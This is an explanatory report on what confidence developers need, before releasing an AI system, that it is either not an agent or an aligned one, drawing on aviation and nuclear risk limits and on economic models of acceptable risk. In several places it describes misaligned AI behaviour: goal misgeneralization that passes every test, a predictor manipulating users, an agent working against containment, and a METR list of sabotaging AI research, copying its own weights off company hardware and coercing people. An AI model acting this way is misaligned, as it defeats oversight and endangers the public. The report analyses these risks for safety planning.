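# How sure developers should be that an AI system is not an agent, or is an aligned one, before releasing it

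## The question and its terms

Before each release, the developer of an advanced AI system has to judge whether the system is safe enough for other people to use. With most software, a wrong judgement leads to financial loss or embarrassment, but many researchers think that with AI systems more capable than the people who built them, it could lead to human extinction. These researchers disagree about how sure a developer must be before release.

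Suppose a company has trained a system that designs drugs and writes research plans better than any human team. Hospitals and drug makers want it. The company argues that the system is safe because it is a tool that answers questions and has no goals of its own, so nothing in it works against anybody. When a reviewer asks what happens if that is wrong, the company replies that any goals the system has are the ones its training was meant to produce. Should the company release the system, and how confident should it be in these two claims first?

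### Tools, agents and aligned agents

An *agent* is a system that chooses its outputs or actions for their effect on the world, in pursuit of some goal. A *tool* computes and reports answers without choosing them to bring about an outcome. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed building powerful AI as a tool. His example, according to an entry on the forum LessWrong, was Google Maps, which plots a route and leaves the driving to the user.

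Common definitions distinguish agents from tools by what a product does. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define an AI agent as a system that uses tools and interacts with its environment to pursue goals with little or no human oversight. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) contrasts instructions such as "translate this text" with outcomes such as "increase customer satisfaction". Either test would probably classify the drug designer as a tool. But a system that only prints text could still be choosing the text for what it will lead people to do. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, allows that a system that can only answer questions may count as an agent. A system that generates a business plan counts as one only if it generates the plan to promote some objective. So two systems could give the same chemist the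 same molecule, and only one of them would be an agent. The difference lies in the process that produced the molecule, and Carlsmith does not assume that anyone could easily tell.

A developer can also create an agent without intending to. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) use "implicit agency" to mean goal-directed behaviour that the designers never specified. They suspect it comes from training on text by humans, who have drives, and from training that rewards outputs for their effect on the people who grade them. They think a system can predict agents accurately without being one. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) expresses more doubt. It argues that a question-answering system whose sole goal is to minimise its future prediction errors has an implicit incentive to make the world more predictable, and to manipulate users into asking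 questions with more predictable answers.

Agency comes in degrees, so a yes-or-no answer to whether a system is an agent is a simplification. According to Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, the degree depends on how goal-directed and intelligent the system is and on its "affordances", the range of actions open to it. Many agents are also harmless. Carlsmith counts AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, as an agent, but it models only the game. He worries about agents that also outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as science or persuasion, and whose models of the world are good enough to represent what gaining power over people would achieve. A system that writes research plans has to model laboratories, budgets and staff, so the drug designer could not count on the limitation that AlphaGo has.

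An agent is *aligned* if it pursues what its developers and users intend, including in situations where nobody tested it. A *misaligned* agent has goals that depart from what they intended. The definition of alignment is demanding because it covers untested situations. A misaligned system can pass every test if it has learned a goal that produces the intended behaviour throughout training and safety testing, but different behaviour once the system is in use. Bengio and colleagues discuss this failure, called goal misgeneralization, in their 2025 paper.

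### A claim with two ways of being true

The company's two replies combine into one claim, that the system is either not an agent or an aligned agent. This claim is false only if the system is a misaligned agent. The company therefore does not need to find out which reply is true, and evidence that leaves it undecided between "tool" and "aligned agent" does not weaken the claim.

The probability that the claim fails is

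P(agent) × P(misaligned, given that it is an agent).

Suppose, for illustration, that the company sees a 10% chance that its system is an agent and a 10% chance that the system is misaligned if it is an agent. The chance that it is a misaligned agent is then 1%, so the company can be 99% confident that the system is either not an agent or an aligned one, while being only 90% confident that it is not an agent.

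The second factor is the chance that the system is misaligned given that it is an agent. For a product that a developer built as an agent, this factor reflects whatever work went into shaping its goals. Nobody may have done that work on a product built as a tool, because the design called for no goals. If the drug designer turns out to be an agent, the company was wrong about what its training produced, so it has weak grounds for vouching for the system's goals. The second factor might then be 60%, and the chance of failure 6%. A developer who multiplies the two doubts as if they were independent will get a number that is too small.

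The claim also has to hold for the system as people use it. Bengio and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that a user can turn a non-agentic system into an agent by asking it what to do to reach a goal and then telling it what happened after each action. The 2026 paper acknowledges that its guarantees do not prevent anyone from building its predictor into an agentic system. Customers can therefore turn a model that was only a tool at release into part of an agent within a month.

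### Three quantities

Arguments about whether a system is safe enough often go wrong because people quote figures for different things. This report uses *p* for the probability that the system is a misaligned agent, and *q* for the probability of catastrophe if it is one. How much confidence an estimate of *p* or *q* warrants is a separate question.

If there is a 1% chance that a system is a misaligned agent (*p*) and a 10% chance that such an agent would cause a catastrophe (*q*), the risk of catastrophe by this route is *p* × *q*, or one in a thousand. Mistaking the 1% for the chance of catastrophe overstates that risk tenfold, and taking "one in a thousand" to mean that the system is 99.9% certain to be a tool or aligned understates the chance of a misaligned agent tenfold.

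Different kinds of work lower *p* and *q*. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) describe Google DeepMind's two lines of defence. The first is better oversight and training, meant to produce an aligned model, which lowers *p*. The second treats the model as an untrusted insider and uses monitoring and access controls to limit the damage if it is misaligned, which lowers *q*. In Carlsmith's argument, misaligned systems could fail at any of several steps before causing an existential catastrophe. They must seek power in ways that do more than a trillion dollars of damage, some of that power-seeking must scale until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity, and the disempowerment must amount to an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith gives each step a probability conditional on the steps before it.

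Carlsmith estimated about a 5% chance of a catastrophe of this kind by 2070. In May 2022, thirteen months after making the report public, he raised his estimate to above 10%. Both figures cover all the AI systems in the world over half a century, so neither is an estimate for a single release. He had called the original number "highly-unstable", and the revision shows that a careful person's best guess can rest on so little evidence that it doubles in about a year. If the company in the example were asked for *p*, it might say one in a thousand. A reviewer should then want to know what evidence supports that figure and how much new evidence it would take to change it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers cannot at present give robust, quantifiable assurances that a system will not behave harmfully.

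Two more terms connect these quantities to the decision. *Tolerated risk* is the highest probability of catastrophe that a decision-maker accepts for a release. *Required confidence* is how probable it must be, on the evidence, that the system is either a tool or an aligned agent. If *p* × *q* must stay at or below the tolerated risk, then the required confidence is 1 − (tolerated risk / *q*). The closer *q* is to 1, the less the company's safeguards help and the more confident it must be that the system is a tool or an aligned agent. Other dangerous industries have decades of practice in setting a number for tolerated risk.

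### Assurance and safety cases

Those industries also use the term *assurance* for the work of justifying a claim that failures will stay below a stated rate. This work usually produces a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. The paper uses the UK Ministry of Defence's definition, which ties the argument to "a given application in a given operating environment". So a safety case for letting fifty vetted chemists query the drug designer would not cover releasing it for download online.

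*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) says that approaches to building safety cases for the most capable AI systems are at an early stage. It also lists as an open problem how to get developers to apply criteria for acceptable risk consistently enough for outsiders to compare them.

Feakins and colleagues argue that developers of advanced AI tend to start their safety cases when the system is finished, and to infer that it is safe to release because testers found nothing wrong. Aerospace engineers also test, but they call an aircraft safe because of decisions they made throughout its design, and the absence of crashes in testing is one part of a longer argument. If an agent and a tool can give identical answers, a company that claims to have built a tool has to draw a good part of its evidence from how it trained the system, and collect that evidence during training.

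### Harms that the claim leaves out

Shah and colleagues sort harms from AI into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. The claim that a system is either not an agent or an aligned one concerns only misalignment. Even if the claim is true and the drug-design AI is a perfectly honest tool, a user who wants a poison can ask for one and get a good answer. This is already a concern in biology. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a commentary with the same title as the report it summarises, Fattahi (2026) reports that 23% of high-performing biological AI tools have potential for misuse.

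The tool can also be wrong. It might miss a drug's toxicity simply because the data were sparse, and people do not reliably catch such errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants did an annotation task with AI help. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI. Shah and colleagues nonetheless expect severe harm from mistakes to be much less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment, because ordinary testing works well when there is no adversary. That seems right for harm on the scale of a catastrophe, but it is less reassuring about harm from a bad drug.

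Structural risks are harms that arise from the interaction of many people, organisations and AI systems, and that fixing any one of them would not have prevented. A company could establish beyond reasonable doubt that its system is either not an agent or an aligned one, and still need separate arguments about all of these risks. Bengio and colleagues limit their 2026 safety argument in much the same way, setting aside human misuse and honest, uncoordinated errors.

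### What makes release different, and what counts as one

Companies often release risky products, and regulators have standard procedures for them. In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, observes that procedures such as crash tests for cars and clinical trials for medical devices suit products whose main danger is to the customer.

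A very capable AI system can fail in many places at once because every copy has the same flaws. When a car part fails in one vehicle out of ten thousand, the failures are spread over months, and engineers have time to notice. By contrast, millions of copies of a model run in parallel, and a situation that triggers bad behaviour in one is likely to trigger it in all the others that encounter it.

A developer may be unable to recall an AI system after releasing it. If the developer keeps the model on its own servers, it can fix or withdraw it everywhere at once. If it publishes the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, nobody can call the copies back, and developers who build on them inherit the flaws, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains. Even a system on the developer's own servers may be hard to withdraw if it is a misaligned agent. Carlsmith compares this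 case with a plane crash or a nuclear meltdown, where the damage is passive. Contamination is hard to clean up, but it does not try to spread, whereas a capable agent with the wrong goals could work against the people trying to contain it. This is also why Shah and colleagues say that developers cannot wait to observe severe harms before deciding how to prevent them.

The people at risk are mostly not customers. A patient in a drug trial signs a consent form, but a catastrophe caused by the drug designer would harm people who had never heard of it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that legal liability for harms to outsiders remains unclear. The company deciding whether to release a system may therefore be liable for only part of the harm that a wrong decision causes.

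All of this applies even without a public launch. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* treats a deployment decision as releasing a system as a model, application or service, which leaves out a company that uses its own system in-house. Apollo Research, which studies the risks of advanced AI, uses the term "internal deployment" for making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. It expects the most advanced systems to be used internally for long periods before any release, and thinks some may never be released. According to METR, a misaligned agent deployed internally could try to sabotage AI research, copy its own weights off the company's hardware, or win over human supporters by persuasion or coercion. Fewer people use an internal system, and the company can watch it more closely, so *q* may be lower. But the system may be working on the company's own code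 and on the training of its successor.

For the safety claim, deployment has to include any operational use, whether by staff or customers. A company that lets the drug designer plan its research for a year before considering release has been running the risk for that whole year. METR says developers should, at a minimum, test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use.

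## Failure rates tolerated elsewhere and the confidence they would imply

The best-known figure for tolerated risk comes from commercial aviation, where a failure that would bring down an airliner should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Writers on AI safety often borrow this figure, but whether it applies to AI systems depends on what it measures.

### How aviation reached one in a billion

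The Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) explains how manufacturers can show that an aircraft's systems are safe enough. The agency requires failures with worse effects to be rarer. A failure that slightly increases the crew's workload may happen once or more in the life of every aircraft. A "catastrophic" failure, which would kill at least two people and usually destroy the aircraft, must be "extremely improbable", meaning that nobody expects it to occur in the entire operating life of all aircraft of that type. Its average probability must be on the order of 10⁻⁹ (one in a billion) per flight hour, or less.

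British regulators derived the figure of 10⁻⁹ per hour from their work on Concorde, which began in the 1960s. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours, and roughly estimated that faults in the aircraft's systems caused a tenth of them. Faulty systems should therefore cause a severe accident less than once in 10 million hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. Adding up every hazard to check that total was impractical, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft has at most a hundred potentially catastrophic failures and gave each a hundredth of the allowance.

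The definition implies a similar rate. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, estimate that all the aircraft of a modern type together make between 100 million and a billion flights, averaging about 90 minutes each. For a failure not to be expected in all that flying, it must be about as rare as one in a billion hours.

The limit applies to one kind of failure in one aircraft's systems, and actual crashes are far more common. According to AIN's *ICAO Flags Safety Risks as Traffic Sets Record* (2025), the United Nations' aviation agency counted 95 accidents on scheduled commercial flights in 2024, a rate of 2.56 per million departures. Ten were fatal, about one per 3.7 million flights. This doesn't mean that manufacturers broke the rule, because the FAA states that its figures are not goals for the accident rate, and most of the accidents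 in the original British estimate had causes other than the aircraft's systems.

A manufacturer also can't satisfy the agency with a calculation alone. With narrow exceptions, no single failure may lead to catastrophe, however low its calculated probability. If experience shows that a failure can happen, the agency won't accept the design just because the calculated probability is below one in a billion. A calculation also covers only the hazards that somebody thought of. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) attribute the system failures behind modern accidents to mistaken safety requirements, and none to software that departed from its specification. Their worst example is the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, where the engineers had not dealt with the danger of one faulty sensor.

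### Reactors, bridges, dikes and cars

Other industries measure different failures over different periods. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* (Behrens and Özcan) gives the nuclear limits in the table below. The structural limits come from American design codes for buildings and bridges, the flood limit from Dutch policy, and the limit for car electronics from the international standard ISO 26262.

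| Field | Failure | Limit or target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Airliner, US | One catastrophic system failure | 10⁻⁹ per flight hour |
| Reactor, US | Damage to the core | 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year |
| Reactor, US | Large release of radioactivity | 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year |
| Reactor, France | Reactor failure | 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year |
| Ordinary building, US | Structural failure that is neither sudden nor spreading | 3 × 10⁻⁵ per year |
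| Bridge, US | Failure of a structural component | About 1 in 4,300 over 75 years |
| Flood defences, Netherlands | Death of any one resident by flooding | 10⁻⁵ per year, by 2050 |
| Car electronics, strictest class | Dangerous random hardware failure | 10⁻⁸ per hour |

A year has 8,760 hours, so one failure in a billion hours of flight is about nine in a million per year of continuous flight. That is close to the French limit for reactors, which is one in 100,000 per year. The two limits appear to differ by a factor of ten thousand because one is stated per hour and the other per year.

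British nuclear regulators rely less on fixed numbers. They require operators to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable". An operator lists the hazards in a safety case and must show that any further reduction in risk would cost out of all proportion to the safety gained. The result differs from plant to plant, and the regulator judges each one individually. Under this principle, a company can't stop at the limit if a cheap extra safeguard is available. The principle also makes cost part of the definition of acceptable risk, which matters a great deal if people would die because an AI system was delayed.

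Nobody ever set a limit for human drivers, so Bloomfield and Rushby start from the rate people already tolerate, which in America is a little over ten fatal accidents per billion miles. Holding a self-driving car to one death per billion miles would mean one death in about 33 million hours at 30 miles an hour. They doubt that the public would accept even this tenfold improvement. Herbert Diess, the former head of Volkswagen, pointed out that Germany has about 3,200 road deaths a year and said that 320 caused by driverless cars would be a disaster. Bloomfield and Rushby think self-driving cars may have to be 100 or even 1,000 times safer than human drivers, which is roughly the safety level of aircraft.

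The failure rate people tolerate depends on more than the number of deaths. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) call it a social and political choice that depends on who bears the risk and who benefits. They note that people tolerate death by car more readily than death by plane or train, and that the United States tolerates gun deaths that many other societies would not.

### A rate for extinction

None of these industries could kill everyone. For AI systems that might, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that developers might need "exceptional" assurance, such as a failure rate of 10⁻¹², or one in a trillion. They reach this number by extending a scale of weak (10⁻³), modest (10⁻⁶) and strong (10⁻⁹) assurance, not by deriving it, and they call all these allocations speculative.

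Scaling the limit by deaths would give a rate far below 10⁻¹² per hour. In the US Bureau of Reclamation's dam safety guidelines, the tolerable chance of failure falls, over part of the range, in proportion to the number of people who would die. An airliner might carry 200 people, and the world holds about 8 billion, which is 40 million times as many. Dividing the aviation limit of one in a billion per hour by 40 million gives about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ per hour. By that reasoning 10⁻¹² is lenient, because it is only a thousand times stricter than the limit for a plane. No one has a method that could confirm either rate for an AI system, and tests alone cannot confirm even the aviation limit.

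Bloomfield and Rushby add that the right value would depend on how many systems are in use. Suppose a million copies of a model run around the clock, and each has a one-in-a-trillion chance per hour of causing a catastrophe. Together they run for 8.76 billion hours a year, so the chance of catastrophe is nearly 1% a year. This calculation assumes the copies fail independently. But copies of one model share their flaws and would probably fail together, so a failure rate per hour of operation describes the danger poorly.

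### What the public expects

Surveys suggest that the public wants something like the aviation standard. In *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, Noetel (2026) reported a University of Queensland survey of 933 Australians, 94% of whom expected AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. According to Noetel, forecasters with good track records put the risk from AI at least 4,000 times higher than that level, and AI experts put it 30,000 times higher.

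Noetel does not explain what the figure of 4,000 compares, and the University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026) repeats it without a definition. It most likely compares expected deaths per year. Noetel likens the risk from AI to five Dreamliners crashing every day, and contrasts this with about 150 airline deaths a year. With 300 people on each plane, five crashes a day would kill about 550,000 people a year, roughly 3,700 times as many. Noetel also puts a passenger's risk of death at one in 30 million per flight, and the lowest forecast of an AI catastrophe at 2% by 2100. Comparing those two risks would instead give a ratio of 600,000.

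Airline deaths also vary widely from year to year. AIN gives 296 for 2024 and 72 for 2023, so the same method would yield a ratio of about 2,000 for 2024 and 8,000 for 2023. "Thousands of times more expected deaths" is a fair summary of what the forecasts imply. But it covers all AI development over the rest of the century, so a developer can't use it to judge whether a particular release falls short.

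The 94% is also a weaker demand than it first appears, because people who ask for aviation-level safety in one question seem willing to settle for much less when offered a trade in another. Half of the respondents would refuse a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer, but up to half might accept it. And 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to reduce the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, which is still 5,000 times one in a million. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), a majority of the national security professionals surveyed put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above what they would tolerate for the sake of pursuing global leadership in AI.

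"Catastrophe" also refers to events of very different sizes in these figures, so a tolerated risk is meaningless unless the harm is specified. The FAA applies the word to events with as few as two deaths. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. An event at that threshold would be terrible but far short of human extinction.

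### From tolerated risk to required confidence

Suppose the drug company from the earlier example has defined catastrophe and tolerates a risk *T* of causing one with each release. Let *q* be the chance that a misaligned agent would cause a catastrophe. By the formula given earlier, the chance *p* that the system is such an agent can be at most *T*/*q*, so the required confidence is 1 − *T*/*q*. If the company tolerates a one-in-a-million risk and puts *q* at 10%, *p* can be at most one in 100,000, and the required confidence is 99.999%.

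The next table gives the largest *p* that the company could accept under other assumptions.

| Tolerated risk | *q* = 1% | *q* = 10% | *q* = 100% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| One in a million | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a million |
| One in a billion | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 in a billion |

Each tenfold cut in *q* lets the company accept ten times as much doubt about the system. If safeguards pushed *q* below *T*, the company would not need to know anything about the system's goals. But *q* is an estimate, and if the company assumes 10% when a misaligned agent would always succeed, the real risk is ten times what the company meant to accept.

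The company may also need to divide *T*, because a limit on the whole release has to cover catastrophes caused by misuse and accidents as well. The British regulators gave aircraft systems only a tenth of the total for the same reason. If misalignment gets a tenth of a one-in-a-million allowance, the required confidence at *q* = 10% rises to 99.9999%.

In nuclear power, as Behrens and Özcan describe it, national regulators define the acceptable risk and operators have to prove that they meet it, whereas AI companies mostly set their own thresholds. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, find no major AI regulatory framework that states acceptable risk as a number. They propose that a public authority set a numerical limit and engineers show whether a system meets it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* puts the choice of criteria in the planning stage, before anyone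 estimates the risk. A company that chose its threshold *T* after estimating *p* could pick a value that its system already met.

### Why the two doubts do not simply multiply

A company may seem able to reduce the risk of releasing a misaligned agent to one in 100,000 by combining two claims. Suppose it is 99% sure that its system is a tool, and 99% sure that the system would be aligned if it were an agent. Multiplying the two 1% doubts gives a risk of one in 10,000, and a little more evidence for each claim would lower it to one in 100,000.

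But a company that set out to build a tool may have done no work on the system's goals, so its 99% confidence that the system is aligned may not hold if the system turns out to be an agent. If the chance that an agent's goals are wrong is instead 50%, the risk of releasing a misaligned agent is 1% × 50%, or one in 200, which is fifty times the earlier figure of one in 10,000.

Working hard on both claims doesn't remove the problem, because one mistake can undermine both. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the company badly misunderstands what its training produces. If it does, there is a 50% chance that the system is an agent and a 50% chance that training gave it the wrong goals. If it doesn't, each of those chances is only 0.5%. A reviewer who looked at the claims one at a time would be about 99% sure of each. But the probability that both fail is

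0.99 × 0.005 × 0.005 + 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.0025,

which is one in 400, and nearly all of it comes from the 1% chance of a basic misunderstanding. More evidence of the same kind on each claim would barely help. The company would need evidence that its understanding of training is sound.

The FAA warns that low calculated probabilities often rest on an assumption that failures are independent, and it expects manufacturers to check that assumption. They look for systems installed so close together that a fault in one could damage its neighbours, for outside events such as a bird strike or a burst tyre, and for design or manufacturing errors that affect several parts at once. Bloomfield and Rushby add that even when separate teams build a component and its backup, nobody can simply assume that the two will fail independently. For the drug designer, the claim that it is not an agent and the claim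 that it is aligned if it is one depend on the same training run, and probably on the same tests and staff. Tests that failed to detect that the system had goals would probably also have failed to detect that those goals were wrong.

The company could protect itself by training and checking the system as if it were an agent, even though it expects a tool. If it doesn't, and the chance that the system would be misaligned if it were an agent stays at 50%, the company has to reduce the chance that the system is an agent to one in 50,000 to bring the risk of releasing a misaligned agent down to one in 100,000.

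### Many releases and many developers

Even if the risk of each release is capped, the total risk grows with the number of releases. If each of *n* releases carries an independent risk *r*, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ, which is close to *n* × *r* when the result is small. Five developers that each release four major models a year make 200 releases in ten years. If the risk per release is one in 1,000, the chance of at least one catastrophe over the decade is 18%. At one in 10,000 it is 2%, and at one in a million it is about one in 5,000.

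Suppose a government wanted to limit the decade's total risk to one in a million. Each release could then carry a risk of at most one in 200 million, and with *q* at 10%, a developer would have to keep *p* below one in 20 million. Systems that companies use only in-house would also count toward the decade's limit.

The risks of successive releases are probably not independent. If all 200 models relied on one alignment method that either works or doesn't, most of the doubt about each model would be doubt about that method, and counting it 200 times would overstate the total risk. But new models come with new training methods and greater abilities, so each adds some new doubt, and *q* may rise as well. The total risk should lie between the risk of the worst single release and the sum of the risks of all releases.

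Developers also differ in how much risk they accept. Imagine that four of them keep each release to a one-in-a-million risk, and a fifth accepts one in 1,000. When each has released one model, the four careful companies account for only four in a million of a total risk of just over one in 1,000, so they can barely reduce the total by making their own models safer. This gives careful companies a good reason to want a common rule. Behrens and Özcan note that nuclear power has one, since all operators in a jurisdiction must follow the same requirements. In aviation, the FAA wants catastrophic failures to be so rare that nobody expects one on any airliner, but it can approve only one type of aircraft at a time, so it asks each applicant for a conservative case.

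### How far the comparison holds

A failure rate per hour suits a machine that can break at any moment. Misalignment is different because training, rather than time in use, largely settles whether a system has the wrong goals. The number of chances to act on those goals grows with time and is part of *q*. So the tolerated risk for a release should cover the system's whole service life.

Aviation looks surprisingly permissive on that basis. A fleet that makes between 100 million and a billion flights of 90 minutes spends between 150 million and 1.5 billion hours in the air. At the limit of one failure per billion hours, it would have between 0.15 and 1.5 catastrophic failures of a given kind over its life. Aircraft have done better than the limit requires. Levy and Perl report no recorded crash of a commercial aircraft due to a failure in software certified under the industry's main standard.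 Still, anyone who demands one in a billion for a single AI release and calls it the aviation standard is asking for far more than regulators require of a new type of aircraft. The demand may be right because extinction is so much worse than a plane crash, but it has to be justified by that difference rather than by aviation's example.

An aviation figure also leaves out the chance that the safety assessment is wrong, which *p* has to include for an AI release. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish how safe a system is from how confident anyone can be in the assessment. An assessor might be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in a billion hours. The same confidence that an AI system is very safe would still leave *p* at up to 5%.

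Aviation can tolerate some mistaken assessments because they can be discovered and corrected. Airlines report incidents, investigators look for the cause, and regulators order repairs or, as with the 737 MAX in 2019 and 2020, ground the whole fleet. The limits also came from experience. The Concorde figure started from an estimate of the existing crash rate. Behrens and Özcan observe that several industries adopted risk thresholds only after a disaster. The United States passed its dam safety law in 1978, two years after the Teton Dam failed. There is no record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate a rate, and nobody would be left to learn from one that caused extinction. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that planning for recovery does not directly apply to existential risks, but think the same techniques could help detect near misses early enough to act.

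Aviation's rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe applies to AI releases better than its numerical failure rates do. If a judgement about the system's goals is the only safeguard against catastrophe, then *q* is close to 1 and one mistake is enough. An aircraft that relied on a single safeguard in this way would normally fail certification, however small the calculated chance of that safeguard failing.

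## Weighing the risk against the cost of waiting

Limits like aviation's one in a billion don't account for what people lose when a product is delayed. The loss is small for a new airliner, because passengers can fly on the old one. But a very capable AI system might cure diseases that will otherwise kill most of the people now alive. Some economists and philosophers therefore calculate how much risk to accept by comparing launching the system with waiting or never launching it. Their answers range from a few hundredths of a percent to 97%, depending mostly on how much they value a richer or longer life and whose lives they count.

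### Economic growth as the prize

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) asks how much extinction risk a planner should accept in exchange for very fast growth. In his simplest model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year, five times the usual American growth rate, but each year of running it carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. The planner chooses how long to run the AI to maximize expected wellbeing.

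Jones compares growth with the risk of death by measuring both in years of consumption. He values a year of an American's life at about $250,000, and the average American consumes about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption. The 1% risk of death from another year of AI therefore costs 6% of a year's consumption, while the gain is 10%, so the planner goes ahead. As people grow richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to what they consume. Once it is worth ten years of consumption, the cost equals the gain and the planner stops.

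How soon the planner stops depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists call the curvature of utility. Under logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. The value of a year of life then rises so slowly that consumption has to grow 55-fold before the planner stops. That takes 40 years, and by then the accumulated chance of extinction is one in three.

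Economists measure the curvature of a utility function with a coefficient of risk aversion, which is 1 for logarithmic utility. At a coefficient of 2, each doubling of consumption adds half as much wellbeing as the one before. The planner then stops after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a total extinction risk of 4%. At a coefficient of 3, the total risk is 2%.

The difference is so large because wellbeing has a ceiling when the coefficient is above 1. By Jones's numbers, the average American is already at six-sevenths of the maximum when the coefficient is 2. Even infinite wealth could add only the last seventh, so nobody should accept more than a one-in-seven chance of death to get it. Ordinary growth of 2% a year would deliver half of that gain in present value anyway, which lowers the highest acceptable risk to about 7%.

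Jones also works out a version in which all the risk comes at once, when people adopt the technology. The table shows the highest extinction risk that the planner would accept.

| Coefficient of risk aversion | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| About 1 (logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

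In slides from two years later, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) summarises the cutoff for coefficients of 2 and 3 as "2% or less", which fits only a coefficient of 3.

In the last column, AI also halves the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The cutoff at a coefficient of 3 rises from 1.9% to 26.5%. Extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra consumption does, and Jones points out that they are in the same units as extinction risk. Someone who would otherwise die of cancer has reason to care about the chance of dying from any cause.

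None of these figures is a forecast. Jones calls the 1% yearly risk made up, and the simplest model is very sensitive to it. If the risk is 2% a year, the first year's risk is equivalent to losing 12% of a year's consumption, which exceeds the 10% gain, so the planner never starts, even with logarithmic utility. In the models, a 10% chance that everyone dies is also no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people disagree, and that their view could justify stricter cutoffs.

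The same reasoning favours paying to reduce the risk first. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's output per head. Jones ran ten million simulations to reflect uncertainty about the size of the risk and how far spending could reduce it, and gave no weight to future generations. On average, it was worth spending about 8% of GDP on reducing the risk. In a third of the simulations, it was worth spending nothing, because the risk was small or money could do little about it.

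### Longer life as the prize

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) treats longer life as the main benefit of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Bostrom's earlier work did much to draw attention to the risk of extinction from AI, so the paper surprised many of his readers. It compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die too unless medicine changes radically.

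The first model offers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom supposes that a successful launch would hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability *x*, it raises life expectancy as long as

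(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any *x* below about 97%. If success adds only 20 years, the right-hand side stays at 40 and the 1,400 becomes 60, so the limit is 33%.

Bostrom has told readers that the model shows only that, under its assumptions, a launch would raise life expectancy at risks of up to 97%. It is not meant to show that such a risk is "acceptable". *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* counts only the interests of people who already exist, a restriction that philosophers call a person-affecting view. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, Bostrom added that he would not endorse this view all things considered, though he regards it as one component of a more plausible view.

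One commenter there described an equivalent bargain, in which 97% of people die for certain so that the other 3% can live 1,400 years. Average life expectancy is the same, but hardly anyone would accept the bargain. Bostrom replied that killing people by lottery might differ morally from letting a technology proceed, even if the numbers match. He may be right, but the example shows that life expectancy leaves out much of what people object to.

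### How long to wait

Developers can also wait and make the system safer, so they seldom have to choose between releasing it now and never releasing it. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* models a launch delay in which one person in 40 dies each year until the launch, and safety work removes a fixed fraction of the remaining launch risk each year. The table shows some of the delays that maximise life expectancy in this model.

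| Yearly cut in the risk | Risk today 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

A long delay makes sense when the initial risk is high and safety work progresses fairly slowly. If the work is very fast, it is finished soon, and if it is very slow, waiting achieves little while people keep dying.

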